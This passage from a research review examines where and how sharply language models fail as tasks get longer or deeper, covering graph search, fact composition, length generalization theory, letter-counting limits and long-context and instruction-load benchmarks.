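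The collapse is clear, but the range of lookaheads over which it happens is uncertain, because with 10 examples per combination the margin of error at 50% accuracy is about 30 percentage points either way. The graph also grows with lookahead and the number of branches. Each branch is about as long as the correct path, so a graph with a lookahead of 100 has at least 200 nodes with two branches and 1,600 with sixteen. The earlier collapse with more branches may therefore come from the longer list of edges as much as from the harder choice.

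The dataset also includes the same graphs written as logic puzzles. Each edge becomes a sentence such as "If someone is movo, then they are retil", and the model only has to name the next step of a proof. R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64, much smaller than with lists of edges. Accuracy levelled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, the rates expected from random guessing.

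### What happens when the edges are in order?

To investigate the cause, Rameshkumar and colleagues removed the need to search by testing chains of up to 1,536 nodes, where the model only has to keep finding the next edge. The models did much better than with two branches, but accuracy still dropped quickly at large depths. They also checked whether answers had been cut off. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached the output limit, and their answers tended to get shorter at the largest lookaheads.

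The third check changed the order of the edges. When the prompt listed a chain in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect. Shuffling the edges made the next one harder to find but didn't change the number of steps or the length of the answer, so neither of those can explain the failures on shuffled chains.

Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is the limit, but for chains, this result suggests a more specific difficulty with finding edges in a long, disordered prompt. Listing the edges in order may also make the task too easy, because a model can copy the list without following any connections. They ran the check only on chains, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse on branching graphs would disappear if the edges were easier to find.

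Lookup failures could also make the drop steeper than a steady error rate would. Following a shuffled chain of $d$ nodes requires about $d$ lookups in a list of about $d$ edges. If the risk of missing an edge grows in proportion to the length of the list, success falls roughly as $e^{-ad^2}$ instead of $e^{-ad}$, where $a$ is a constant. The relative width then shrinks from 2 to just under 1, which is still far from the 0.1 typical of the letter-counting test.

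R1's written reasoning supports the lookup explanation. The researchers read its reasoning on graphs with three branches and a lookahead of at least 300, and sorted the errors by hand. A single response could contain several errors.

| Error in R1's reasoning | R1 found no path (20 responses) | R1 gave a wrong path (20 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a listed edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Missed one of the edges leaving the start | 5 | 3 |
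| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

After missing an edge, R1 usually continued correctly along the wrong branch, much as the model that writes 7 × 9 = 73 then correctly carries the 7. But these graphs are well beyond the collapse threshold, and the first errors to appear near it could be different.

Newer models still fail on deep deductions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, yes-or-no questions about facts and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. All did well at shallow depths, but most declined sharply after depth 10, and several came close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. The prompts were well within the models' advertised context windows, but that doesn't guarantee that a model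 will find the right rule in the prompt.

### Missing facts, too little computation or too little training?

A model can fail a question with several parts because it doesn't know one of the facts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to rule this out. Their questions combine dates of historical events, for example by asking the model to put four events in order. They counted a question only if the model gave each fact consistently across several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly on its own. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still failed 12% of the remaining questions that combined two facts, 69.8% of those that combined four and 81.1% of those that combined eight.

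Missing knowledge can't explain those failures. The jump between depths 2 and 4 is hard to attribute to depth alone, because the questions at depth 2 are of a different, easier type, about two events more than 50 years apart. Question type also matters when depth is fixed. At depth 4, another model, Qwen3-8B, failed between 38.5% and 92.9% of the time, depending on the type.

Yu and colleagues then put all the facts in the prompt, using fictional people and places. They report that Qwen2.5 still failed 88.9% of the questions whose parts it had answered correctly, but their results for the separate question types add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%. By either figure, combining the facts was hard for the model. But only 36 of the 165 questions met that condition. In the other 129, the model got at least one sub-question wrong even with the facts in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't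 rule out lookup as a major cause of failure.

When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write a long chain of thought, it solved 23 of the 32 questions it had failed at depths 4, 6 and 8. Its failure rate no longer rose with depth. It was 28.6% at depth 4 and 23.1% at depth 8, compared with 56.8% and 92.3% without the long reasoning. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. Many of the original failures therefore came from too little computation before the answer.

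In theory, a transformer's number of layers needn't tightly limit how far it can look ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 129 steps for 10 layers. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a transformer trained evenly on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger. Another, trained on simple random graphs, was inaccurate even at a lookahead of 5, because examples in such graphs become exponentially rarer as the lookahead grows.

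### Does deeper training move the limit?

Yu and colleagues tested this directly by training versions of Qwen2.5 on different sets of depths, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows how often each version failed questions whose parts it could answer.

| Depths in training | Failure at depth 4 | Failure at depth 6 | Failure at depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
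| 2 and 4 | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6, with more training | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with more training | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

When the model is trained on examples up to depth 4, its failure rate rises above 50% between depths 4 and 6. When training extends to depth 6, this happens between depths 6 and 8. The collapse threshold stays just beyond the deepest training examples. The depth labels are approximate, because the depth-4 group includes some questions with 7 facts, but the improvement at depth 8 when training includes depth-8 examples is too large for this to explain.

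Training at greater depth can make a model worse on other inputs. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) trained a small transformer on nested brackets. The standard version handled flat inputs of length 1,000 perfectly but failed on every input with one more level of nesting than in training, even at length 5. A version trained on deeper nesting reached depth 7 but could no longer handle long inputs. *Internalized Experience* (2026) found a similar specialization in models trained at a single depth, which scored 12.2 percentage points higher at that depth than at others in one set of synthetic tasks. Training on longer sequences didn't automatically help with shorter ones.

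Whether a model can handle more steps than it was trained on also depends on the procedure it learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with scrambled symbols for the numbers. Some versions learned to work forwards from a starting value and others to work backwards from a result. After training on problems with 2 to 5 steps, both scored close to 100% on problems of that length that suited their procedure. On problems with 6 to 9 steps, the forward version still scored 97.1%, but the backward version fell to 38.9%. Reinforcement learning on these longer problems raised the backward version's score to 96%, while further practice on short problems lowered it to 25.6%.

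The forward result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the fragment-matching account, since the model had never trained on such long problems. Similar evidence comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as new arrangements of the calculation. The models learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided ones remained difficult.

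Training a model on skills separately often isn't enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on problems with 3 to 5 linked parts helped considerably if the model had earlier seen worked solutions to two-part problems. Without those, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The success on problems with 3 to 5 parts in *Select and Improve* doesn't show a model going beyond its training depth, because the reinforcement learning used problems of that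 size.

More data and larger models can also lead to success on new combinations, provided that the training data covers enough of the possible ones, according to work cited in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). Combining more problems in each training example doesn't always improve results, though. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the average benchmark score was 28.1% after training on single maths problems, 30.3% after training on pairs and 29.8% after training on linked sets of three.

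These experiments favour limited training depth over fragment matching as the reason small models fail just beyond their training range, with lookup errors and too little written reasoning adding to the problem. This explanation is less certain for the large commercial models. Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that R1 and o3-mini fail beyond the complexity typical of their training examples, but they couldn't check this because DeepSeek and OpenAI haven't published the training data.

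## Why do procedures learned on short inputs fail on longer ones?

Length generalization means solving instances longer than any seen in training. To measure it, researchers train a model on inputs up to a certain length, check that it has mastered those, and then test it on longer ones. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

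In early experiments, models often generalized poorly to longer inputs. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters to add 15-digit numbers, and the models couldn't add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalize to 60 digits, but adding more examples made little difference past a certain point. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite this as evidence that more data and larger models often don't improve generalization to longer inputs, even though they reliably improve most other measures. In 2022, Anil and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on various reasoning problems also generalized badly to longer ones.

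### Rules that only work on short inputs

A transformer processes each token by attending to earlier tokens, which it selects by content, position or both. In the simplest scheme for representing positions, the model learns a separate set of numbers for each one. A model that has seen only 50 positions has learned nothing about the 51st, so it may well fail there. Huang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by starting each training input at a random position. Their models learned all the positions the tests would use but still failed on some tasks.

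A wrong rule can also give the right answer on every short input. For example, a model may have to copy a string after a separator. If the string has 20 symbols, the next symbol to write is always 20 places back, so the rule "look back 20 places" works. A model trained on strings of up to 50 symbols can learn 50 such rules, one for each length, and have none for a string of 51.

As another example, suppose a model has to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced, but learns to accept balanced strings only if they are nested at most four levels deep. The shortest string that exposes the mistake is five opening brackets followed by five closing ones. The wrong rule and the right one agree on every shorter string, so no number of shorter training examples can teach the model the difference. Even among the 42 balanced strings of 10 brackets, only that one exposes the mistake. This may also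 explain why longer sums helped Nogueira's models more than additional sums did.

### Copying with and without repeats

Copying has a better rule, which uses content instead of position. Suppose the string is k d m r and the model has just written k. It can continue like this:

1. Take the last symbol written, k.
2. Find the k in the original string.
3. Write the symbol that follows it there, d.

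Repeating these steps produces m and r. Two layers of attention are enough to do this. The first records which token came before each token, and the second contains a part called an induction head, which finds the token that came after a k. The rule doesn't depend on length, so it works as well for 400 symbols as for 4.

Copying a string by finding the last written symbol in the input and writing the symbol after it can fail when symbols repeat. In "a b b a", one b is followed by b and the other by a. Matching the last two symbols would work here, because "a b" and "b b" each occur only once, but longer strings contain longer repeats. In a random string of two letters, the longest repeated stretch is typically about 10 letters if the string has 50 letters and about 16 if it has 500. A rule that matches just enough context for the training strings will eventually find two matches in a longer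 string, with nothing to determine which is the right one.

Huang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Their transformers could copy strings longer than those in training only when no symbol repeated.

### What can a transformer learn for every length?

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to mirror the computations of a transformer. The workshop paper *Understanding Length Generalization by Thinking Like Transformers* identified tasks on which transformers generalize strongly to longer inputs, and used RASP to show that a simple transformer can represent the correct solution. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs exactly when a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task. The conjecture matched their experiments, but RASP-L had no complete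 definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no such program.

C-RASP, a version based on counting, does have an exact definition. A program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Huang and colleagues also let programs check symbols a fixed distance back and use repeating position patterns such as odd and even. For example, the same program can recognize balanced brackets in a string of any length. It counts the opening and closing brackets so far, checks that the closing ones have never outnumbered the opening ones, and checks that the two counts are equal at the end.

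| Has a C-RASP program | Has none |
|---|---|
| Are there more a's than b's? | Is the number of 1s even? |
| Are the brackets balanced? | Ignoring filler symbols, is the last letter a b? |
| Copying a string without repeats | Copying any string |

Parity, the question of whether an input contains an even number of 1s, is harder than it looks because the answer flips with every additional 1, while a program of fixed size can make only a fixed number of comparisons. A transformer could handle short inputs by learning each even count separately, but it would then fail at the first even count it hadn't learned.

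Copying fails because counts hold too little information about the string. A C-RASP program passes information from one half of its input to the other through a fixed number of counts, plus a few symbols near the boundary. Ten counts over 1,000 positions hold about 100 bits, but an arbitrary string of 1,000 zeros and ones contains 1,000 bits. At a million positions, the counts hold about 200 bits, while the string contains a million.

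For tasks that do have a program, Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee about an idealized learner. The learner is given every possible input up to length $n/2$ and considers only transformers that get all of them right. It picks one of these that is close to the simplest, by a measure that penalizes extra layers, high numerical precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. From some value of $n$ onward, the transformer it picks is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. This is because the penalty leaves a finite number of candidate procedures, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough for every wrong one to have made a mistake, only correct procedures remain.

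Real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs, and it adjusts the weights in small steps instead of searching for the simplest solution. The guarantee is therefore a reason to expect success, but it doesn't ensure it. It also doesn't rule out success on tasks without a C-RASP program when the test inputs are only twice as long as the training inputs. The evidence that transformers fail on those tasks is mainly experimental.

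The experiments support it well. Huang and colleagues tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the four without.

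Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, extended the test to 125 regular languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length on languages inside C-RASP but fell soon after it on the others. Ten times as much training data didn't change this. For each language, the main results come from the best training run with the settings that did best on the longest test strings. The failures are especially convincing because even the best run failed. The successes show that a transformer can generalize on the languages inside C-RASP, but a typical run may do worse.

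Languages inside and outside C-RASP can look very similar. For example, the language of strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa is in C-RASP, but replacing bbaa with aabb gives a language that is not. Yang, Veseli and colleagues provide an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given regular language is in C-RASP. It would be of limited use to someone deploying a language model, since few practical tasks are described that exactly.

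### Does writing out the steps remove the limit?

A chain of thought should help here too. Without one, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0, meaning those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. The circuit's gates can take a majority vote over many inputs, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the length of the problem's input. Parity is in TC0, but tracking five objects through a long series of swaps probably isn't, because each swap acts on the result of the one before.

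A transformer that uses a chain of thought can carry out any computation, given the right weights. But Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that if the model writes its reasoning in a fixed set of symbols, the procedure it learns is still guaranteed to work on longer inputs only for problems in TC0.

The proof uses the limited summary that makes copying impossible. Everything the model writes, including its final answer, depends on the input only through the counts and the last few symbols, however long the chain of thought. Ten counts over an input of 1,000 bits can take about $10^{30}$ combinations of values, compared with about $10^{301}$ possible inputs. The number of combinations grows only polynomially with input length, so a TC0 circuit could look up the answer in a table.

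The proof shows that the idealized learner will fail repeatedly if the test inputs are sufficiently longer than the training inputs. It doesn't establish that twice as long is enough, or that a model must fail on every longer instance of a harder problem.

Within TC0, a chain of thought can make the difference between success and failure, but its format matters. Here are two ways of working out the parity of 0010100, with E for even and O for odd:

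- A running tally, with one letter per digit: E E O O E E E
- A log of changes, which starts with E and adds a letter only for each 1: E O E

To write the log, a model only has to alternate the letters and stop when it has written one more letter than there are 1s. This requires comparing two counts, which C-RASP allows. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on strings of up to 30 digits and tested them on strings of up to 60 digits. The models that wrote logs generalized to 60 digits, but those that kept a tally failed to.

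Harder problems often require a model to return to a particular place in the input, which causes the same trouble as copying. They may also require it to find the latest of several values for the same item, which is another form of the filler-symbol question from the table. Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem by giving every position a unique label. For the second, they have the model log each change with its old and new values.

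Suppose box 7 starts at 0 and its log is 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. The log contains two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the box now holds 1. The model gets the current value by counting these changes, without finding the most recent one.

With both the logs and an unlimited supply of labels, the idealized learner no longer faces this barrier. It can learn to carry out any computation, using a chain of thought that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Real models have a finite vocabulary, but a finite set of labels is enough for them because their context window is also finite.

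In the experiments, with labels alone, the small transformers tracked five objects through 1.7 times as many swaps as in training, and adding change logs improved this further. But the new format may not be enough by itself, because this training also put extra weight on the most important tokens.

Kraus and colleagues also tried the labels on three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using numbers as labels and five worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy generally improved, most on longer problems. Some of the gain came from the models following the instructions more reliably, since without labels they sometimes failed to do so and scored below random guessing. In a separate test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without showing their reasoning. They did much better when comments in the code recorded a variable's old and new values each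 time it changed.

### Do large pretrained models have the same limits?

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task. Large language models train on vast amounts of text, and the frequent repetition in it might teach them to copy reliably. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer*, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

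The models copied random strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly up to 50 tokens, the longest the researchers tried. They did poorly at finding the symbol next to a repeated symbol's first occurrence, even though that task has a C-RASP program and copying with repeats doesn't. At lengths well represented in a model's training data, that data may matter more than whether a length-independent rule exists.

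Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy longer texts, which were paragraphs of about 500 tokens in randomized lorem ipsum, the mock Latin used as filler text. The models sometimes made errors, nearly always just after a token that had different continuations elsewhere in the paragraph, where an induction head would find conflicting matches. But lorem ipsum reuses a small vocabulary, so many of its tokens are ambiguous in this way, and some of the pattern could be coincidence. The models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning helped them choose between the matches.

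These errors may not strictly be failures of length generalization, because large models are trained on many texts longer than 500 tokens. Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what length should count as new for a given model.

In a second, more controlled experiment, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It scored 100% on every task with a C-RASP program and less on every task without one. The pretrained models had been worse at finding the symbol to the left of a given one than the symbol to the right, although the theory treats these tasks as equally hard. Fine-tuning removed that difference. So training can correct an imbalance between abilities, but in this model it didn't produce reliable copying beyond the training length. The model is small and has an old design, and no comparable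 experiment settles whether the same is true of the largest current models.

### At what length, and how abruptly?

The guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee) gives the first numerical bounds for transformers, which apply to modified versions with one or two layers. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) does the same for a restricted kind of two-layer C-RASP program.

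Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no general formula gives the length by which any two different C-RASP programs must disagree, even for programs with two layers. For any equation in whole numbers, such as $x \cdot y = z$, they can write a program that accepts a string only if the numbers of x's, y's and z's in it solve the equation. If the formula existed, we could find out whether the equation has a solution by comparing this program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to the length the formula gives. But mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can do this for all equations, so the formula can't exist.

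A bound does exist for transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. The required length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case it really is that long. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, add the number of training examples to the calculation. If a model fits $N$ random training strings of length up to $K$, then with high probability its error rate on longer random strings satisfies

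$$\text{error} \le \frac{\rho B}{N \, a_C(K)}$$

Here $B$ depends mainly on the size of the networks, and $\rho$ is a constant between 1 and 2. $C$ is a length such that any wrong rule makes a mistake on at least one string no longer than $C$. $a_C(K)$ is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries, where each try succeeds with probability 1 divided by the number of different symbols. If $K$ is less than $C$, this probability is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

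If there are two symbols and $C$ is 20, the probability is about one in a million at length 20 and 56% at length 40. Doubling the length of the training strings therefore improves the bound as much as using 590,000 times as many strings. In Henry and colleagues' experiments, models also learned more from a few long strings than from many short ones with the same total number of tokens. But the value their formulas give for $C$ grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it can't provide a useful collapse threshold for a commercial model.

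The theory also doesn't predict how abrupt the failure will be. In experiments, Yang, Veseli and colleagues describe accuracy on problems outside C-RASP as "rapidly collapsing", but their first group of test strings spans lengths 51 to 100, which is too wide a range to distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline.

A wrong rule doesn't have to produce a performance cliff. The model that accepts balanced brackets only up to four levels deep makes no random errors, and its rule has a sharp limit. Here is how it would do on random balanced strings:

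| Number of brackets | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 16 | 77% |
| 22 | 50% |
| 32 | 20% |
| 40 | 9% |

The collapse threshold is 22 brackets. The decline is fairly gradual, with a relative transition width of about 0.8, because the share of strings nested more than four levels deep rises slowly with length. If every test string consisted of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing ones, the same model's accuracy would fall from 100% at 8 brackets to 0% at 10.

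## How abruptly do current models fail as inputs grow?

Dai and Fan's counting test, which covers 205 models released between 2023 and 2026, is the most direct measurement of how steeply current models fail on longer inputs.

The model is given a row of identical letters and must count them without tools, replying with one whole number. The test starts with a single letter and adds one at a time until wrong answers clearly dominate. Dai and Fan chose identical items because nothing about a letter shows how many came before it. A model that writes "50 so far" in its reasoning cannot mark which letter was the 50th.

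Dai and Fan tested some models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements. The median limit is 50 letters, and the highest is 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. In 256 measurements, wrong answers set the limit. In 38 others, the model ran out of output tokens first, so the measured limit is only a lower bound. The remaining two ended in technical errors.

Newer models don't always count further than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 letters, Opus 4.7 about 157, and Opus 5 between 132 and 179, depending on whether reasoning was on.

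### How narrow is the fall?

The typical relative width of a tenth comes from only nine of the 205 models. One attempt at each length is enough to locate a limit with a statistical fit, but it gives little information about the success rate near that limit. Dai and Fan therefore scanned each of ten models five more times around its limit and pooled the results. The table shows six of the ten models.

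| Model | Limit (letters) | Increase in length from 80% to 20% success | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 11 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 32 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 44 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 41 | 0.43 |

Some of the declines may be steeper than they appear, because Dai and Fan smoothed the success rate by averaging each length with the five on either side. A model that went from always right to always wrong at a single length would still appear to decline over about 7 letters, so GPT-5's width of 9 is close to the narrowest the method can show. GPT-5.6 Sol does decline gradually, from 93 letters to 134.

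The limits are fairly repeatable. In the nine models that don't let users control sampling randomness, the five repeat scans had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of the limit. But these scans started at 80% of the known limit or higher, so they couldn't have detected a much earlier failure. When Dai and Fan started from shorter rows, five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave limits from 290 to 394, so they don't interpret differences of 20 to 30% between two models.

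Dai and Fan tried eleven versions of the row on 16 models to see how much the symbol and separator matter. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the limits, and differences between versions accounted for 6%. The rest came from noise and from models reacting differently to the same version. The ranking of models is therefore fairly stable, but a single model's limit can still change a lot between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's limit fell from 370 to 42 when section signs replaced commas, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's barely changed.

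### What goes wrong past the limit?

Many of the wrong answers follow a pattern. In one scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors past its limit, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. Asking for the answer in words didn't remove these errors. When asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 attempts, on rows of up to 479 letters. It had kept track of the lower digits but dropped a hundred. Other wrong answers cluster at round numbers. Neither kind would look suspicious to someone who didn't know the true count.

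Reasoning typically doesn't raise the limit. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median change in the limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The limit rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

Sixteen of the reasoning runs used up their output allowance, which could have hidden a gain. Quadrupling the allowance moved the median change only from zero to one letter, but ten of the sixteen still didn't reach a clear limit. The median also doesn't describe every model, since several DeepSeek models that counted to between 10 and 15 without reasoning reached at least 70 with it.

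Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer, and in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from the written steps. Many models wrote out their own copy of the row and counted that instead. One continued to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual string.

The same models do far better when each step has its own place in the input, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count at about 90 letters, followed a shuffled chain of roughly 300 links from word to word. GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting limit of 115, tracked a simple four-state machine through 320 steps with 97% accuracy. In a test about objects that swap places, reasoning raised the limit by a median factor of 4.6 across 13 models, compared with 1.07 for counting.

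Copying is an intermediate case. Dai and Fan had two models pass the row to a software tool by writing it out again. Sonnet 5 copied it exactly up to 448 items and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 420. Past those points, Gemini dropped blocks of 50 to 200 items, and Sonnet 5 repeated material, making its copy up to 475 items too long. An AI agent that passes data to a tool this way can corrupt the data without any error message. Passing a reference to the stored original would avoid the problem.

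### Does the model still know the count?

Dai and Fan looked for the letter count inside six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They fitted a linear readout, which uses a weighted sum of the network's internal values to estimate how many letters it has processed. Within the models' limits, the rounded estimate from an early layer was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time.

Past the limit, the early-layer estimate still rose as the row got longer, but at a third to a half of its former rate in five models and hardly at all in the sixth. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. No layer gave the exact count any more. The early layers therefore still hold a rough estimate of quantity that doesn't reach the answer. This is a weaker finding than showing that a model holds the correct count but doesn't output it.

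A readout shows only that information is present, so Dai and Fan also tested whether the models use it. They replaced the internal states for the last 8 to 12 letters with states from a row of a different length, leaving the text unchanged. The models then often continued from the other row's count, and did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. This is good evidence that these states carry the running total, at least in those three models.

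### Is counting relevant to longer work?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Dai and Fan compared time horizons with counting limits in 24 models and found a correlation of 0.74 after accounting for general capability. They had screened 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance correlation more likely, but this one remained significant after a correction for the screening.

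The counting limit's practical value is less certain. When Dai and Fan predicted time horizons for models from developers left out of the fit, it explained an estimated 6 percentage points more of the variation than general capability alone, with an uncertainty range from −24 to +30. They warn that they haven't shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long-running work, and they find it unclear why the two should be related, since agents can take notes. The Claude Opus results are another reason for caution, because using the counting limit to measure endurance would make Opus 4.7 about a quarter as good as Opus 4.6.

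### Do long documents cause a sudden drop?

Real documents are full of landmarks, so the counting results may not carry over to them. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, doubling the length at each step. The tasks include finding items hidden in a long text, combining scattered facts, tracing connections in a graph, learning from examples and understanding code. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 100.

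Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost a roughly constant number of points with each doubling of input length. Beyond that, they split into two groups. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and 1 million tokens. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, GLM-4.7, which ran without reasoning, fell from 30.1 to 7.0, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4.

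Truncation is a simpler explanation for these last two drops, which Huang and colleagues call cliffs. According to Dai and Fan's list of models, both models have context windows of about 200,000 tokens. When an input doesn't fit, the ATLAS software cuts out its middle, so at 256,000 tokens neither model received the whole text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that results beyond 128,000 tokens mix real weakness with such overflow. Neither drop was from high to low success, since Opus 4.5 lost less than a fifth of its score and GLM-4.7 was already doing badly.

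Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better example of a real loss in performance, because its window holds about a million tokens. On finding hidden items, it averaged 85.0 over inputs up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 over inputs up to 1 million. On learning from examples, it still averaged 98.3 over the full range. How well a model handles long inputs therefore depends on the task.

Those averages don't show whether the loss was sudden, and with lengths that double at each step, ATLAS can't show narrow transitions.

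A test that increased input length in smaller steps did find an abrupt loss in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for incomplete answers, fell by nearly half, from 0.556 to 0.302, when inputs grew by 25%, from 40% to 50% of the maximum context. However, the model was only moderately successful before the drop, and a partial-credit score can't be converted into a success rate. Because the result comes from one small, older model, it would be a mistake to expect the same percentages in a current one.

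### What happens when the instructions pile up?

Inputs can also become harder because they contain more instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on texts made of random nouns, each with a list of replacement rules, such as changing every "lake" to "stone". The texts had 20 to 10,240 words, and the lists had 1 to 256 rules. The study covers 2,958 answers and 642,430 individual replacements, all from this one 2024 model.

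Kutomanov separates two kinds of failure that an overall accuracy figure would combine. In the first, the model writes a wrong word but keeps the rest of the text in order. In the second, which happened in 995 answers (about a third), the answer loses its structure because the model skips or merges lines or stops early. The scoring counts every replacement after that point as wrong, so one lost line can make it seem that the model forgot hundreds of rules.

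The two failures have different causes. All else equal, each doubling of the rule list cut the odds of a correct replacement by about a third. The model made more errors on rules near the end of a long list and on words late in the answer. It also did much worse when a larger share of the words needed replacing. With eight rules, it made about half the replacements correctly in texts with eight distinct words and nearly all of them in texts with 64.

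Whether the model lost the structure depended on the length of the text and the share of words to replace. The number of rules made no difference once those two were fixed. According to Kutomanov's fitted formula, half of all answers lose their structure at about 190 words if every word needs replacing, and at about 3,900 words if one distinct word in sixteen does. This may be because the model keeps its place by matching the last words it wrote to the original text, as an induction head does, and every replaced word breaks the match. Kutomanov didn't test this explanation.

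Kutomanov's fitted curves imply that GPT-4o mini would still get nearly every replacement right with 128 rules, under the easiest conditions for everything except the number of rules. The study's headline figures for the same conditions appear to show accuracy nearly halving when the list grows by a fifth, with a capacity of 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct replacements and 44 to 46 rules at 50%. But the calculation behind those figures adds together the penalties for all the rules in the list, while any single replacement is affected only by the length of the list and the position of its own rule.

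Other models can respond differently to the same kind of load. Kutomanov cites IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which models write a business report that must include up to 500 given words. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of required words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined exponentially.

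### Which loads produce cliffs?

Kutomanov's formulas make it possible to compare these slopes with the counting results. They describe success by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 80% to 20% lowers the log-odds by 2.77. If each doubling of a load lowers them by $k$, then

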